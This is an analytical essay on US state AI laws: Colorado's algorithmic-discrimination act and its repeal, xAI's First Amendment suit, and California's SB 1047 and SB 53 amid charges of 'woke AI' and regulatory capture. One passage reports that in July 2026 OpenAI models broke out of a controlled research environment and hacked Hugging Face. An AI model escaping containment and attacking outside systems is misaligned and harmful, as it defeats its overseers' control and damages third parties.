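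Legislators struggled to agree on how to revise the law. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats asked for a delay until January 2027, but the legislature adjourned without changing anything. Polis called a special session in August. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025) describes heavy lobbying there by industry and consumer groups. Legislators agreed only to move the law's starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

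### How critics recast the law as "woke AI"

R Street, a free-market think tank, criticized the law both before and after Trump's order against "woke AI". In a 2024 article, written soon after Polis signed the law, R Street objected to red tape, the burden on small developers and the prospect of conflicting state laws, without using the word "woke". After the July 2025 order, with the law's duties unchanged from a year before, R Street described it as part of a "more serious" woke AI threat and called such bills "DEI-inspired".

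R Street had an argument for the new description. A state law binds every company it covers, while a developer that gives its chatbot progressive views binds nobody else, and its customers can choose another product. If Colorado had required progressive views, its law would have been more serious than anything Google did with Gemini. R Street supported that premise by tracing the state bills to Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its "equity assessments". This establishes a shared vocabulary and purpose, but Colorado's assessments concerned unlawful discrimination, which the state had to define by reference to civil rights law.

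Some critics objected to both the politics behind the law and its cost. A columnist for Colorado Politics (2025) blamed the law on people who "see oppression even before it exists" and, in the same passage, complained of "ridiculously costly" rules.

The most influential critic was David Sacks, an investor and Trump's White House AI and crypto czar. On a podcast in October 2025, he predicted that state bans on algorithmic discrimination would bring back "woke AI", according to a transcript excerpt on All-In Predictions (2025). In a December interview covered in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he claimed that Colorado's law made any disparate impact illegal and held the developer liable along with the business that made the decision. He asked how developers could know all the ways people would use their models. He also argued elsewhere,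 according to MeriTalk, that developers could comply only by building a "DEI layer" into their models to block outputs with a disparate impact.

Sacks was right that developers had duties too, and his worry about unforeseen uses is practical, not ideological. The law largely addressed that worry by making developers responsible only for foreseeable risks from intended and contracted uses. When he described the law's treatment of disparate impact, he left out the word "unlawful" and the standard of reasonable care. In the same interview he dismissed the wave of state AI bills as a "knee-jerk reaction" to "horror stories", which resembles the complaint about doomers. But he was describing state regulation in general there, and he used the word "woke" for Colorado.

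### Would the law have forced "false results"?

Trump made the most testable version of the ideological complaint in his December 2025 order on state AI laws. He wrote that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment or impact, Colorado Politics reported. Whether it does depends on how a company responds to an unequal result.

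Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and a model gives each a score. The scores are equally accurate for both groups in the sense that, for instance, of the applicants who score 80, 80% in each group would do the job well.

| Score | Share who would do the job well | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 60% | 10 | 20 |
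| 20 | 20% | 40 | 50 |

If the employer interviews only those who score 80, it selects 50 people from group A and 30 from group B. The ratio is 0.60, well below the four-fifths threshold, even though the score is accurate for everyone.

The employer could lower the cutoff to 60 for everyone and interview 60 people from group A and 50 from group B, a ratio of 0.83. That adds 30 interviews, and 18 of those 30 people would do the job well. The scores don't change, so the model has produced nothing false.

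Lowering the cutoff for group B alone would make the numbers equal at 50 each. The scores would again be unchanged, but the employer would reject 10 people from group A while interviewing 20 people from group B with the same score. The objection to this is about fairness rather than truth. It is also illegal, because Congress banned separate cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests in 1991.

The choice is harder if the employer has room for only 80 interviews. To reach four-fifths, it would have to replace six people from group A who scored 80 with six from group B who scored 60. It could expect a small loss, about one fewer good candidate among those it interviews, but six people would lose an interview because of their group.

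Retraining the model, by contrast, can change the scores themselves. A developer might penalize the model during training for unequal selection until it gives the 20 middle-scoring people in group B a score of 80. Then 50 people in each group would score 80, but only 36 of the 50 in group B (72%) would do the job well, compared with 80% in group A. The score would be a false result for group B, so what Trump warned about could happen in this case.

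Retraining can also make a model more accurate. If the model penalizes employment gaps that do not affect performance, and more people in group B have them, removing that input would narrow the difference between the groups and improve the predictions.

The claim weakens further when the training data reflect past bias. Developers rarely know who would do a job well, so they rely on records such as supervisors' ratings of earlier employees. On the figures above, the records imply that 54 people in group A and 46 in group B would do well. Suppose biased supervisors had marked down employees like those in group B, so that eight capable applicants now look incapable. The groups would actually be equal, and the original score would match the records perfectly but underrate group B. Correcting it would remove a false result. However, a gap alone does not prove such bias, and a developer who equalizes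 the scores without other evidence, such as sales figures or a work test, is guessing.

Colorado's statute required none of these adjustments. It set no selection ratio and did not mention the four-fifths rule. The employer in the example would have had to assess the gap as a possible risk, describe how it had responded, and give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision and a chance to appeal. It could have checked whether the score predicted performance and looked for an alternative with a smaller gap. If the score had passed both checks, the employer could have argued that the remaining gap was lawful, because employment law permits valid selection tools. A secret adjustment that made scores less accurate for one group would have been hard to defend as reasonable care.

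The critics' better argument is about incentives. A company unsure what the attorney general would consider reasonable, and facing penalties of $20,000 per violation, might have found it safest to equalize results across groups without investigating further. Employers have had the same incentive under disparate-impact rules for decades. Colorado never enforced the law, so nobody knows how many companies would have done this. Trump's order was therefore defensible in using the word "may" but not in using "force".

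### xAI and the First Amendment

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. Its main claim was that Colorado would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to change what Grok says.

xAI argues that a language model's output is its developer's speech. Developers choose the training data, decide which answers to reward, write standing instructions and add filters, and xAI calls these choices editorial, like a newspaper's. Colorado's law prohibits some differential treatment but allows the kind meant to increase diversity. xAI says this exception requires developers to distinguish favored from disfavored discrimination and build the state's opinion into their models. The result, it argues, would be "progressive ideology instead of the truth".

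xAI again cited Gemini's images of Vikings and popes as evidence that models differ in ideology. It also cited a puzzle in which a user needs gas from a station 100 feet away and asks whether to walk or drive. Grok answered "drive", and its rivals answered "walk". xAI attributed the rivals' answer to "eco-bias", but it looks more like poor reasoning, since the car has to be at the pump. None of these examples involves a decision about a job or a loan.

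The best reply rests on that gap. Colorado regulated the use of AI in decisions about people, and answering a question about climate change or the Founding Fathers is not such a decision. The law left out question-answering chatbots and disclaimed any obligation that would infringe freedom of speech. xAI counters that Grok is high-risk because recruiters use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers use it in underwriting. But a written recommendation to reject an applicant is still part of a hiring decision. Discrimination law already forbids employers from posting signs that invite only men to apply, even though those signs consist of words.

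xAI's complaint about disclosure is harder to dismiss. Developers had to publish how they managed the risk of algorithmic discrimination, a term whose definition rests on a disputed view of fairness. The exclusion for chatbots also depended on the content their use policies prohibited. A court might accept the rules on decisions and still strike down some of these requirements. On the other hand, a federal judge had already refused to suspend a California law on disclosing training data while xAI challenged it, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, noted. xAI's appeal was pending.

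The company also called the law's key terms too vague, objected that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states whenever that conduct affected a single Colorado resident, and argued that the diversity exception violated equal protection. As evidence, it quoted Polis and Weiser at length, although their complaints were about cost and the suit was about ideology.

### The Justice Department and equal protection

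The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, 2026. This was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) used the language of Trump's orders in its announcement. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, condemned laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Her colleague Brett Shumate repeated Trump's charge about false results but dropped the qualifier "may".

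The legal argument was narrower. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) explains that the department made two claims, both based only on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits the government's power to treat people differently by race or sex.

One of the department's arguments was that Colorado's law compelled discrimination. The department reasoned that if statistics alone can make a company liable, the company will adjust its models by race and sex until the disparity disappears. When places are limited, helping one person this way displaces another. The example with 80 interviews shows that this can happen. The best reply is that statistics alone did not create liability under Colorado's law, which required unlawful impact and a failure of reasonable care. A company could also have reduced a disparity by validating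 its tool, removing a bad input or lowering a cutoff for everyone. The department's reasoning would threaten Title VII's disparate-impact provisions as much as Colorado's law, and the department pursued the same idea two months later in its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines.

The other claim, that Colorado authorized discrimination through the diversity exception, has more support in the text, which lists an ideological purpose and exempts those who share it. Colorado could reply that the exception covered only efforts to expand a pool, such as advertising a job more widely, and did not permit choosing among the people in it. The state had also preserved all claims under other laws, so an employer who used the exception to turn away white applicants would still have violated Title VII. Yet "redress historical discrimination" is a broad phrase, and "customer pool" could be read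 to cover offers that only some groups receive. Legislators could have met the objection by deleting only the exception.

### The pause and the replacement

No judge decided any of these questions. On April 27, three days after the Justice Department's filing, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser. According to *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, xAI would wait to request an injunction until Weiser had adopted final rules for the law or its replacement. Weiser would not enforce the 2024 law or investigate violations until 14 days after a ruling on that request. McDermott described the order as the court blocking the law, but both sides had asked for it. McDermott also described the pause as general, whereas Cooper and colleagues understood it to protect only xAI.

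Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. Polis signed it on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the requirements for risk-management programs, impact assessments, reports to the attorney general and developers' disclosures about discrimination risks.

Under SB 26-189, people keep most of their individual rights. A company must tell them when an automated system helps make a consequential decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a person review the decision. Developers must still document a system's intended uses, limitations and categories of training data. For the first three years, companies get 60 days to fix a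 violation before the attorney general can act.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supports stronger rules, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many of the industries likely to use such systems are exempt. The amended law is hardly a fairness rule, because it requires a company to explain that it used an automated system but not to find out whether the system discriminates. Existing discrimination laws still apply, but if an applicant suspects that a tool is biased, there will no longer be an impact assessment for the attorney general to demand.

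EPIC noted that the changes might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The changes removed most of what the equal protection claims challenged, but an objection to compelled disclosure could still apply to the notices. McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well.

The suit was still open and enforcement still on hold in October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Weiser scheduled a hearing on his proposed rules for October 26. At the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and too little time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. As of December 2026, the replacement is weeks from taking effect, and the constitutional challenge to it is unresolved.

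### Why Colorado repealed its law

Concern about compliance costs explains the repeal best. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised in June 2024 to revise the law, citing those costs. That was more than a year before Sacks called the law woke and almost two years before xAI sued. Their plan to abandon advance disclosure matched much of what the legislature did in 2026. SB 26-189 also drew on the recommendations of a working group that Polis convened in the fall of 2025.

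But complaints about cost had failed to produce a revision in two attempts, so something else must explain why the third succeeded. The lawsuit is an obvious candidate. Nobody had introduced an amending bill that year when xAI sued, and one appeared a week after the Justice Department joined the suit. The deadline is another candidate, because the session was to end in mid-May and the law was to take effect on June 30, whether or not anyone sued. The suit probably added urgency. It may also help explain why legislators removed the duty of care along with the paperwork, since the state's leaders had proposed only to lighten the compliance burden in 2024. However, Polis had disliked liability without intent from the start, so this change also had a source within Colorado.

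There is little sign that the "woke" label influenced the people who repealed the law. Democrats, who held the governorship and had passed the original bill, cited jobs, investment and compliance as their reasons. Even The American Conservative, which endorsed Dhillon's attack on "woke DEI ideology", attributed the rewrite to slow job growth, unhappy businesses and Democrats' "buyer's remorse". Politicians do not always admit what influences them. But a Democrat who feared the label would have had reason to act in 2025, when Sacks and R Street began using it, and the legislature chose only to wait that year.

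The label had more effect in Washington, where it helped turn a dispute about compliance into a civil rights case. It remained useful there after the law's repeal. In July 2026, two months after the repeal, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a new federal proposal against ideology in state AI laws. The proposal named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

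## California's frontier safety bills and the charge of regulatory capture

Critics began calling Colorado's law "woke" more than a year after it passed, but the labels for frontier safety rules came before the rules did. By June 2023, eight months before California's first major frontier bill, opponents of AI regulation were already talking about "doomers" and "regulatory capture." One of their first targets was an executive who had asked Congress to regulate his own industry.

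### The 2023 calls for licensing

Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability, with tests before release and published results (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Senators of both parties liked the idea. The law firm Pillsbury listed Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a new federal AI agency.

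The Mammoth Times quoted a critic named Hedger, who called the testimony "another stupid occupational license". Altman later clarified that regulatory capture was bad and that rules should apply only above the threshold, so that they left open-source models and small startups alone. But Hedger's argument did not depend on Altman's motives. IBM had also asked for regulation at the hearing, and companies of that size could comply with a licensing regime even if it held back smaller developers. This is Peltzman's milder theory, in which a rule favors large firms whether or not they planned it.

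Altman's testimony gave the critics some support. He said that OpenAI offered its most capable models only through its own services, partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to monitor for misuse. A license that rewarded this kind of control would have favored OpenAI over developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. But control over a model also has a safety benefit, so the fact that OpenAI's advice served its interests does not show that self-interest motivated it.

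By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's retreat from licensing is odd if it had valued licensing mainly as a barrier to rivals, although it may have concluded that Congress would never pass the licensing law it wanted.

### Andreessen's Baptists and doomers

Three weeks after the hearing, Marc Andreessen combined both labels in an essay published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on June 6 that he called the people spreading a moral panic about AI "Baptists" and those taking advantage of it "Bootleggers".

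In Yandle's theory, bootleggers were businesses that profited when a law closed their competitors. Andreessen stretched the term to include anyone who received a salary or grant to "foster AI panic", and wrote that professional AI safety experts and ethicists "are paid to be doomers". He predicted that the bootleggers would win protection from competition, as he believed the big banks had after the 2010 financial reforms. By his own standard, his optimism deserves the same suspicion, since his firm invests in AI companies and he ended the essay by promising to back more of them.

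He also argued on the merits. He wrote that AI is "math", with no goals and no life, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is a category error, and that those who believe it cannot name a testable hypothesis. The demand for a test was fair in 2023, but there is now some relevant evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it suggests that AI models can do harm without being alive.

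Andreessen applied the word "doomer" to people who worry about hate speech and misinformation and people who expect mass unemployment, as well as those who fear extinction. He described algorithmic bias as the mathematical counterpart of hate speech and warned readers against "thought police". An influential investor had thus joined algorithmic bias and extinction risk in one essay two years before Trump's order against "woke AI". But he blamed "coastal elites" rather than a political party, and he acknowledged that the people worried about extinction resented sharing their cause with the people worried about speech. His complaint concerned what chatbots may say, not hiring or lending.

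### Effective altruist money and the charge of distraction

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, as summarized in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Four senators active on AI had one fellow each: the Democrats Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

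The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed the fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the institute had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Meta, runs Open Philanthropy with his wife. He has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk.

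Andreessen feared that talk of extinction would bring regulation, while the critics in Politico's report feared it would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would "tie the hands of tech firms". Most of the people who made this charge of distraction wanted stronger regulation. Conservative outlets used the same facts differently. The Daily Caller News Foundation, for example, retold Politico's story but described the funder as "left-wing", although the fellows worked for senators of both parties.

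The funding was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for such fellows, and small compared with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. But it gave a group of donors access, and a fellow who came straight from OpenAI had an obvious conflict of interest. To establish capture, a critic would still have to show that those donors or companies had shaped a rule to their own advantage. California's frontier safety bills, introduced soon afterward, are one place to look for such a rule.

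### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure Biden had used, and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that trained a covered model further, or "fine-tuned" it, became a developer under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that lowering the $100 million floor would have required another law.

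The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

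Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The developer would then have had to undergo an independent audit every year, submit an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model.

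The bill did not require companies to get a license. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) stressed that companies would not need a government agency's permission before training a model, and called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

Liability depended on reasonable care, as in Colorado's law. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also sue for damages and a court order.

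One clause on reasonable care is directly relevant to the charge of capture because it said a court could consider whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. An elaborate protocol at one company would therefore have raised the standard for its rivals. The comparison was not conclusive, but a safety-minded developer could reasonably have expected to gain from it.

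### The opponents and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The usual account of regulatory capture would have predicted support from the three opponents, since they could all have afforded to comply. Support for safety rules also need not extend to fairness rules. Less than two years after Musk backed the bill, his company xAI sued to block Colorado's fairness rule.

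Investors and trade associations objected to the bill on behalf of smaller firms. a16z (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder investment and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry. A coalition letter from the tech trade association CCIA (2024) argued that the bill's effects went "far beyond 'Big Tech'" and would reach independent labs and academics. Few academics train models that cost $100 million, so the letter was right about them only if the bill affected people who use other developers' models.

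SB 1047 might have put developers of open models at a disadvantage. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that its penalties and its restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation across the country, according to a statement on Publicnow. The bill's duty of care extended to copies of a model that other people had modified or combined with other software. A developer can cut off a user who misuses a model on its own servers, but it loses that control once it publishes the model. The bill partly recognized this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, and its supporters insisted in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still publish a model after testing it. Doing so would still have carried more legal risk than a closed competitor faced. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models as a result, the academics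 and startups building on them would have been worse off, even though the bill gave them no duties.

SB 1047's best-known political opponents were Democrats. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district is in Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while it largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Her letter was published by the House Science Committee Democrats. The charge of distraction had until then been mostly a complaint about lobbying, but Lofgren used it to oppose a particular bill. This argument is weak because SB 1047 did not prevent legislators from passing a separate bill on discrimination. Her objection that nobody yet had standardized tests for critical harm was better. She also wrote that firms would have to follow guidance that did not exist, but the bill's later text only required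 them to "consider" it.

Lofgren and seven other House Democrats, including Ro Khanna, also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to a later letter from the House Science Committee Democrats. Khanna warned that the bill would punish entrepreneurs, Opportunity Now reported in *Silicon Valley Reps*. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". San Francisco Mayor London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener's, also opposed it, KQED reported. The motives of the bill's opponents evidently came under suspicion too, since Pelosi had to deny that she was protecting her daughter, who might have run against Wiener for Congress.

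The California legislature's votes on SB 1047 were more partisan than the public argument about it. All four sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that in one Senate committee, five Democrats voted for the bill and the two Republicans did not vote. The full Senate passed it 32–1 in May, according to California Compute, so at most one Republican voted against it then. By August the Assembly's appropriations committee was dividing along party lines, KQED reported, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave an early count of 41–9 for the Assembly's vote on August 28. Republican legislators had begun to oppose the bill, but they were taking up an argument that Democrats in Congress and technology companies were already making.

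The dispute was also a rough test of two theories about industry motives, capture and distraction. If frontier rules served large developers, as the capture theory holds, those developers should have wanted this bill, but most of the largest did not. If talk of catastrophe served to postpone regulation, as the distraction theory holds, they should have kept up that talk while fighting the bill. Some did fight it, but KQED reported that prominent industry figures, many of whom had raised safety concerns themselves, were now dismissing those worries as science fiction. Anthropic's support does not fit the distraction theory either, and it could fit the capture theory only for that one company.

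Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that its thresholds measured a model's size and cost instead of its risk (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and imposed strict standards on large models doing "even the most basic functions". Four months earlier, Colorado had defined high-risk AI by what people use a system for, the same criterion Newsom said the bill ignored.

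Newsom faulted the bill partly for leaving small developers out, which runs against the complaint about startups. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, disagreed with those who saw no problem, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence. He did not call anyone a doomer. According to California Compute, he also announced a panel that included Li to develop a scientific analysis of AI risks.

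### SB 53

In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and this time Newsom signed the bill. The new law relies mainly on disclosure. Only large frontier developers must write and publish a safety framework. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, frontier developers making less than $500 million must provide a less demanding transparency report.

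Late amendments made the law less strict for large developers too. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a copy of the analysis at California Compute (2025). The new maximum is a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Developers must assess the risks of models they use only internally, but they send summaries confidentially to the state's emergency services office instead of publishing them. The law also preempts local rules on frontier models, so developers don't have to comply with separate rules in cities such as San Francisco.

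In California, a bill's official sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. This bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, none of which is an AI developer.

### Does SB 53 shut out startups?

A company with $20 million in revenue that builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, so SB 53's safety duties do not apply to it. If it has raised enough from investors to train its own frontier model, it must publish the lighter report but not a framework. The exemption is generous, perhaps too generous to address Newsom's original worry, because revenue is a poor measure of what a well-funded startup can build. It also refutes the claim that the law keeps startups out with excessive paperwork.

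One reply from critics of frontier rules is that a later legislature could remove today's exemption, and that a disclosure law makes licensing more likely. This fear has some basis. Senators of both parties supported licensing in 2023, and New York has since passed its own frontier safety rule, the RAISE Act. But California dropped the heavier duties and cut the penalties between SB 1047 and SB 53, and Altman had stopped asking for a license by then. The prediction that a licensing law will follow is a good reason to oppose that law, but it is little evidence of whom SB 53 burdens.

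Fixed costs are a stronger objection, because a framework costs about the same to write whatever the company's size. At $5 million a year, which is probably high for a law built on disclosure, full compliance would equal 25% of revenue for the company with $20 million, if the law applied to it in full. It would equal 1% for a company that has just passed $500 million, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to Kahn. The critics are right that the burden falls unequally and is heaviest just above the threshold. But a cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to stop a company that can already pay to train a frontier model.

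The complaint about open models was more serious against SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they do about risk, and open developers can do that. But they cannot promise to monitor users or withdraw a model, so their descriptions may look worse than those of closed rivals, and customers and journalists may hold that against them. Some of this disadvantage would reflect a real difference in risk. A critic who calls it capture needs to show that the difference does not exist or that the law makes it look larger than it is.

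SB 1047's supporters tried to reassure people by arguing that many leading developers were already doing similar tests and disclosures. That point also supports the critics' strongest reply, that a rule making everyone do what one company already does costs that company almost nothing but raises its competitors' costs. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, citing Thierer, adds that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate, so incumbents often end up writing the rules.

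Under SB 53, though, the competitors who bear the full duties also have revenue above $500 million. The law could give one large developer a small advantage over another, or over a fast-growing challenger, but that is far less than driving startups out of the market. Large developers may also have influenced the law by weakening it. If they asked for the lower penalty, the confidential assessments and the ban on local rules, that would be capture in Stigler's sense as much as a barrier to entry would be. Critics on the left have more reason to make that accusation than investors do.

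### Sacks and Amodei in August 2026

The argument had become more personal by the summer of 2026. Kahn's account begins with the *All-In* podcast, co-hosted by David Sacks, who was by then a former White House official. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on the show that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this hubristic and repeated a charge he had first made in October 2025, that Anthropic was using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet.

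An Anthropic spokesperson called the alleged remark "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not directly denied it. Baker reported the remark secondhand, and Anthropic has an interest in denying it, so the remark is poor evidence for either side.

Amodei answered the charge of capture in a post on X, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. He noted that many of the rules Anthropic had favored exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or applied only to the most advanced models. He also thought it was too simple to expect all regulation to end in capture, or to expect all of it to restrain corporate power, since the result depends on what the rule contains.

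SB 53 and SB 1047 did both have exemptions for startups. Amodei's claim that such rules disadvantage companies like his own is weaker. If Anthropic already tests its models and publishes its safety policies, a law requiring this barely slows it down. An exemption for startups also doesn't show how a rule affects Anthropic's nearest rivals, which are too large to be exempt. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had a strong incentive to present its commercial interests and the public interest as the same.

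Sacks replied that any regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers. He said models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, while China would not impose the same delay. This is a serious objection to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023, but it does not apply to SB 53, which does not make developers wait for approval. Sacks was therefore no longer arguing against the rules California had passed.

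Kahn agreed with Amodei on this point. He observed that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even though large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is a little too favorable to regulation, because almost anyone can open a restaurant. The price of computing power keeps most companies out of frontier AI, and Amodei expects it to concentrate economic power in the industry with or without regulation.

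The remaining disagreement is about who should hold the technology. Kahn reported that Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replied to such criticism that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. He did not specify what a developer should do with a model that is too dangerous to publish and could not be recalled afterward. A frontier rule covering such models could burden Anthropic's open competitors far more than Anthropic, and a revenue-based exemption would not help the largest of them.

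## Anthropic as a target of both labels

Sacks first accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, while he was still in the White House and ten months before his exchange with Amodei over a "DMV for AI". Within about a week he had also tied the company to "woke AI". That dispute was about regulating AI, but in February 2026 President Trump also called Anthropic woke in a contract dispute, because it would not lift two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude.

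### The October 2025 posts

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, shared a short essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He argued that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity, and that they must admit the danger before anyone can "tame it", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. He described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". The next day, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was pushing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He also blamed the company for much of the new state regulation.

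A couple of days later, Sacks responded to a Bloomberg column that said the administration was targeting Anthropic for its principles. He wrote that Anthropic had chosen to position itself "as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. In another post, he claimed that the company aimed to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, posted that "doomers" were natural allies of the left.

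Krishnan's remark was broader than Sacks's. Sacks had accused one company of using Democratic states, whereas Krishnan treated worry about catastrophe as a sign of which side a person was on. He gave Republicans an almost pure party cue, indicating whom to distrust without discussing any bill. His view fits the earlier record poorly. Elon Musk, who is not on the left, had backed California's SB 1047, and several Democrats in Congress had opposed it.

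Amodei replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He cited Anthropic's federal contracts, its support for Trump's AI Action Plan and its hiring of senior former Trump officials. He agreed with Vice President Vance that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and wrote that managing its effects should be "a matter of policy over politics". He also denied that Claude was politically biased. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* remarked that these were obvious positions for the head of an American AI company, and that Amodei was stating them because of Sacks's accusation. Amodei did not change his position on the underlying disagreement, which was whether states should regulate AI before Congress does.

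### State bills, Biden officials and bias in Claude

Sacks was right that Anthropic had promoted regulation through a Democratic state. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed in Congress, endorsed California's SB 53. But the company did so publicly, and Amodei had proposed a federal standard months earlier, so "backdoor" suggests more concealment than there was. The complaint that Anthropic was the main cause of the state bills is also weak, because outside groups had sponsored SB 53 and Colorado's law drew on a Connecticut bill.

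The word "woke" is harder to match to anything Anthropic did. At the time, Sacks was using it to describe the effects of state bans on algorithmic discrimination, and SB 53 contains no such ban. He may have meant that Anthropic wanted fairness rules, but his phrase included no example of one it had supported.

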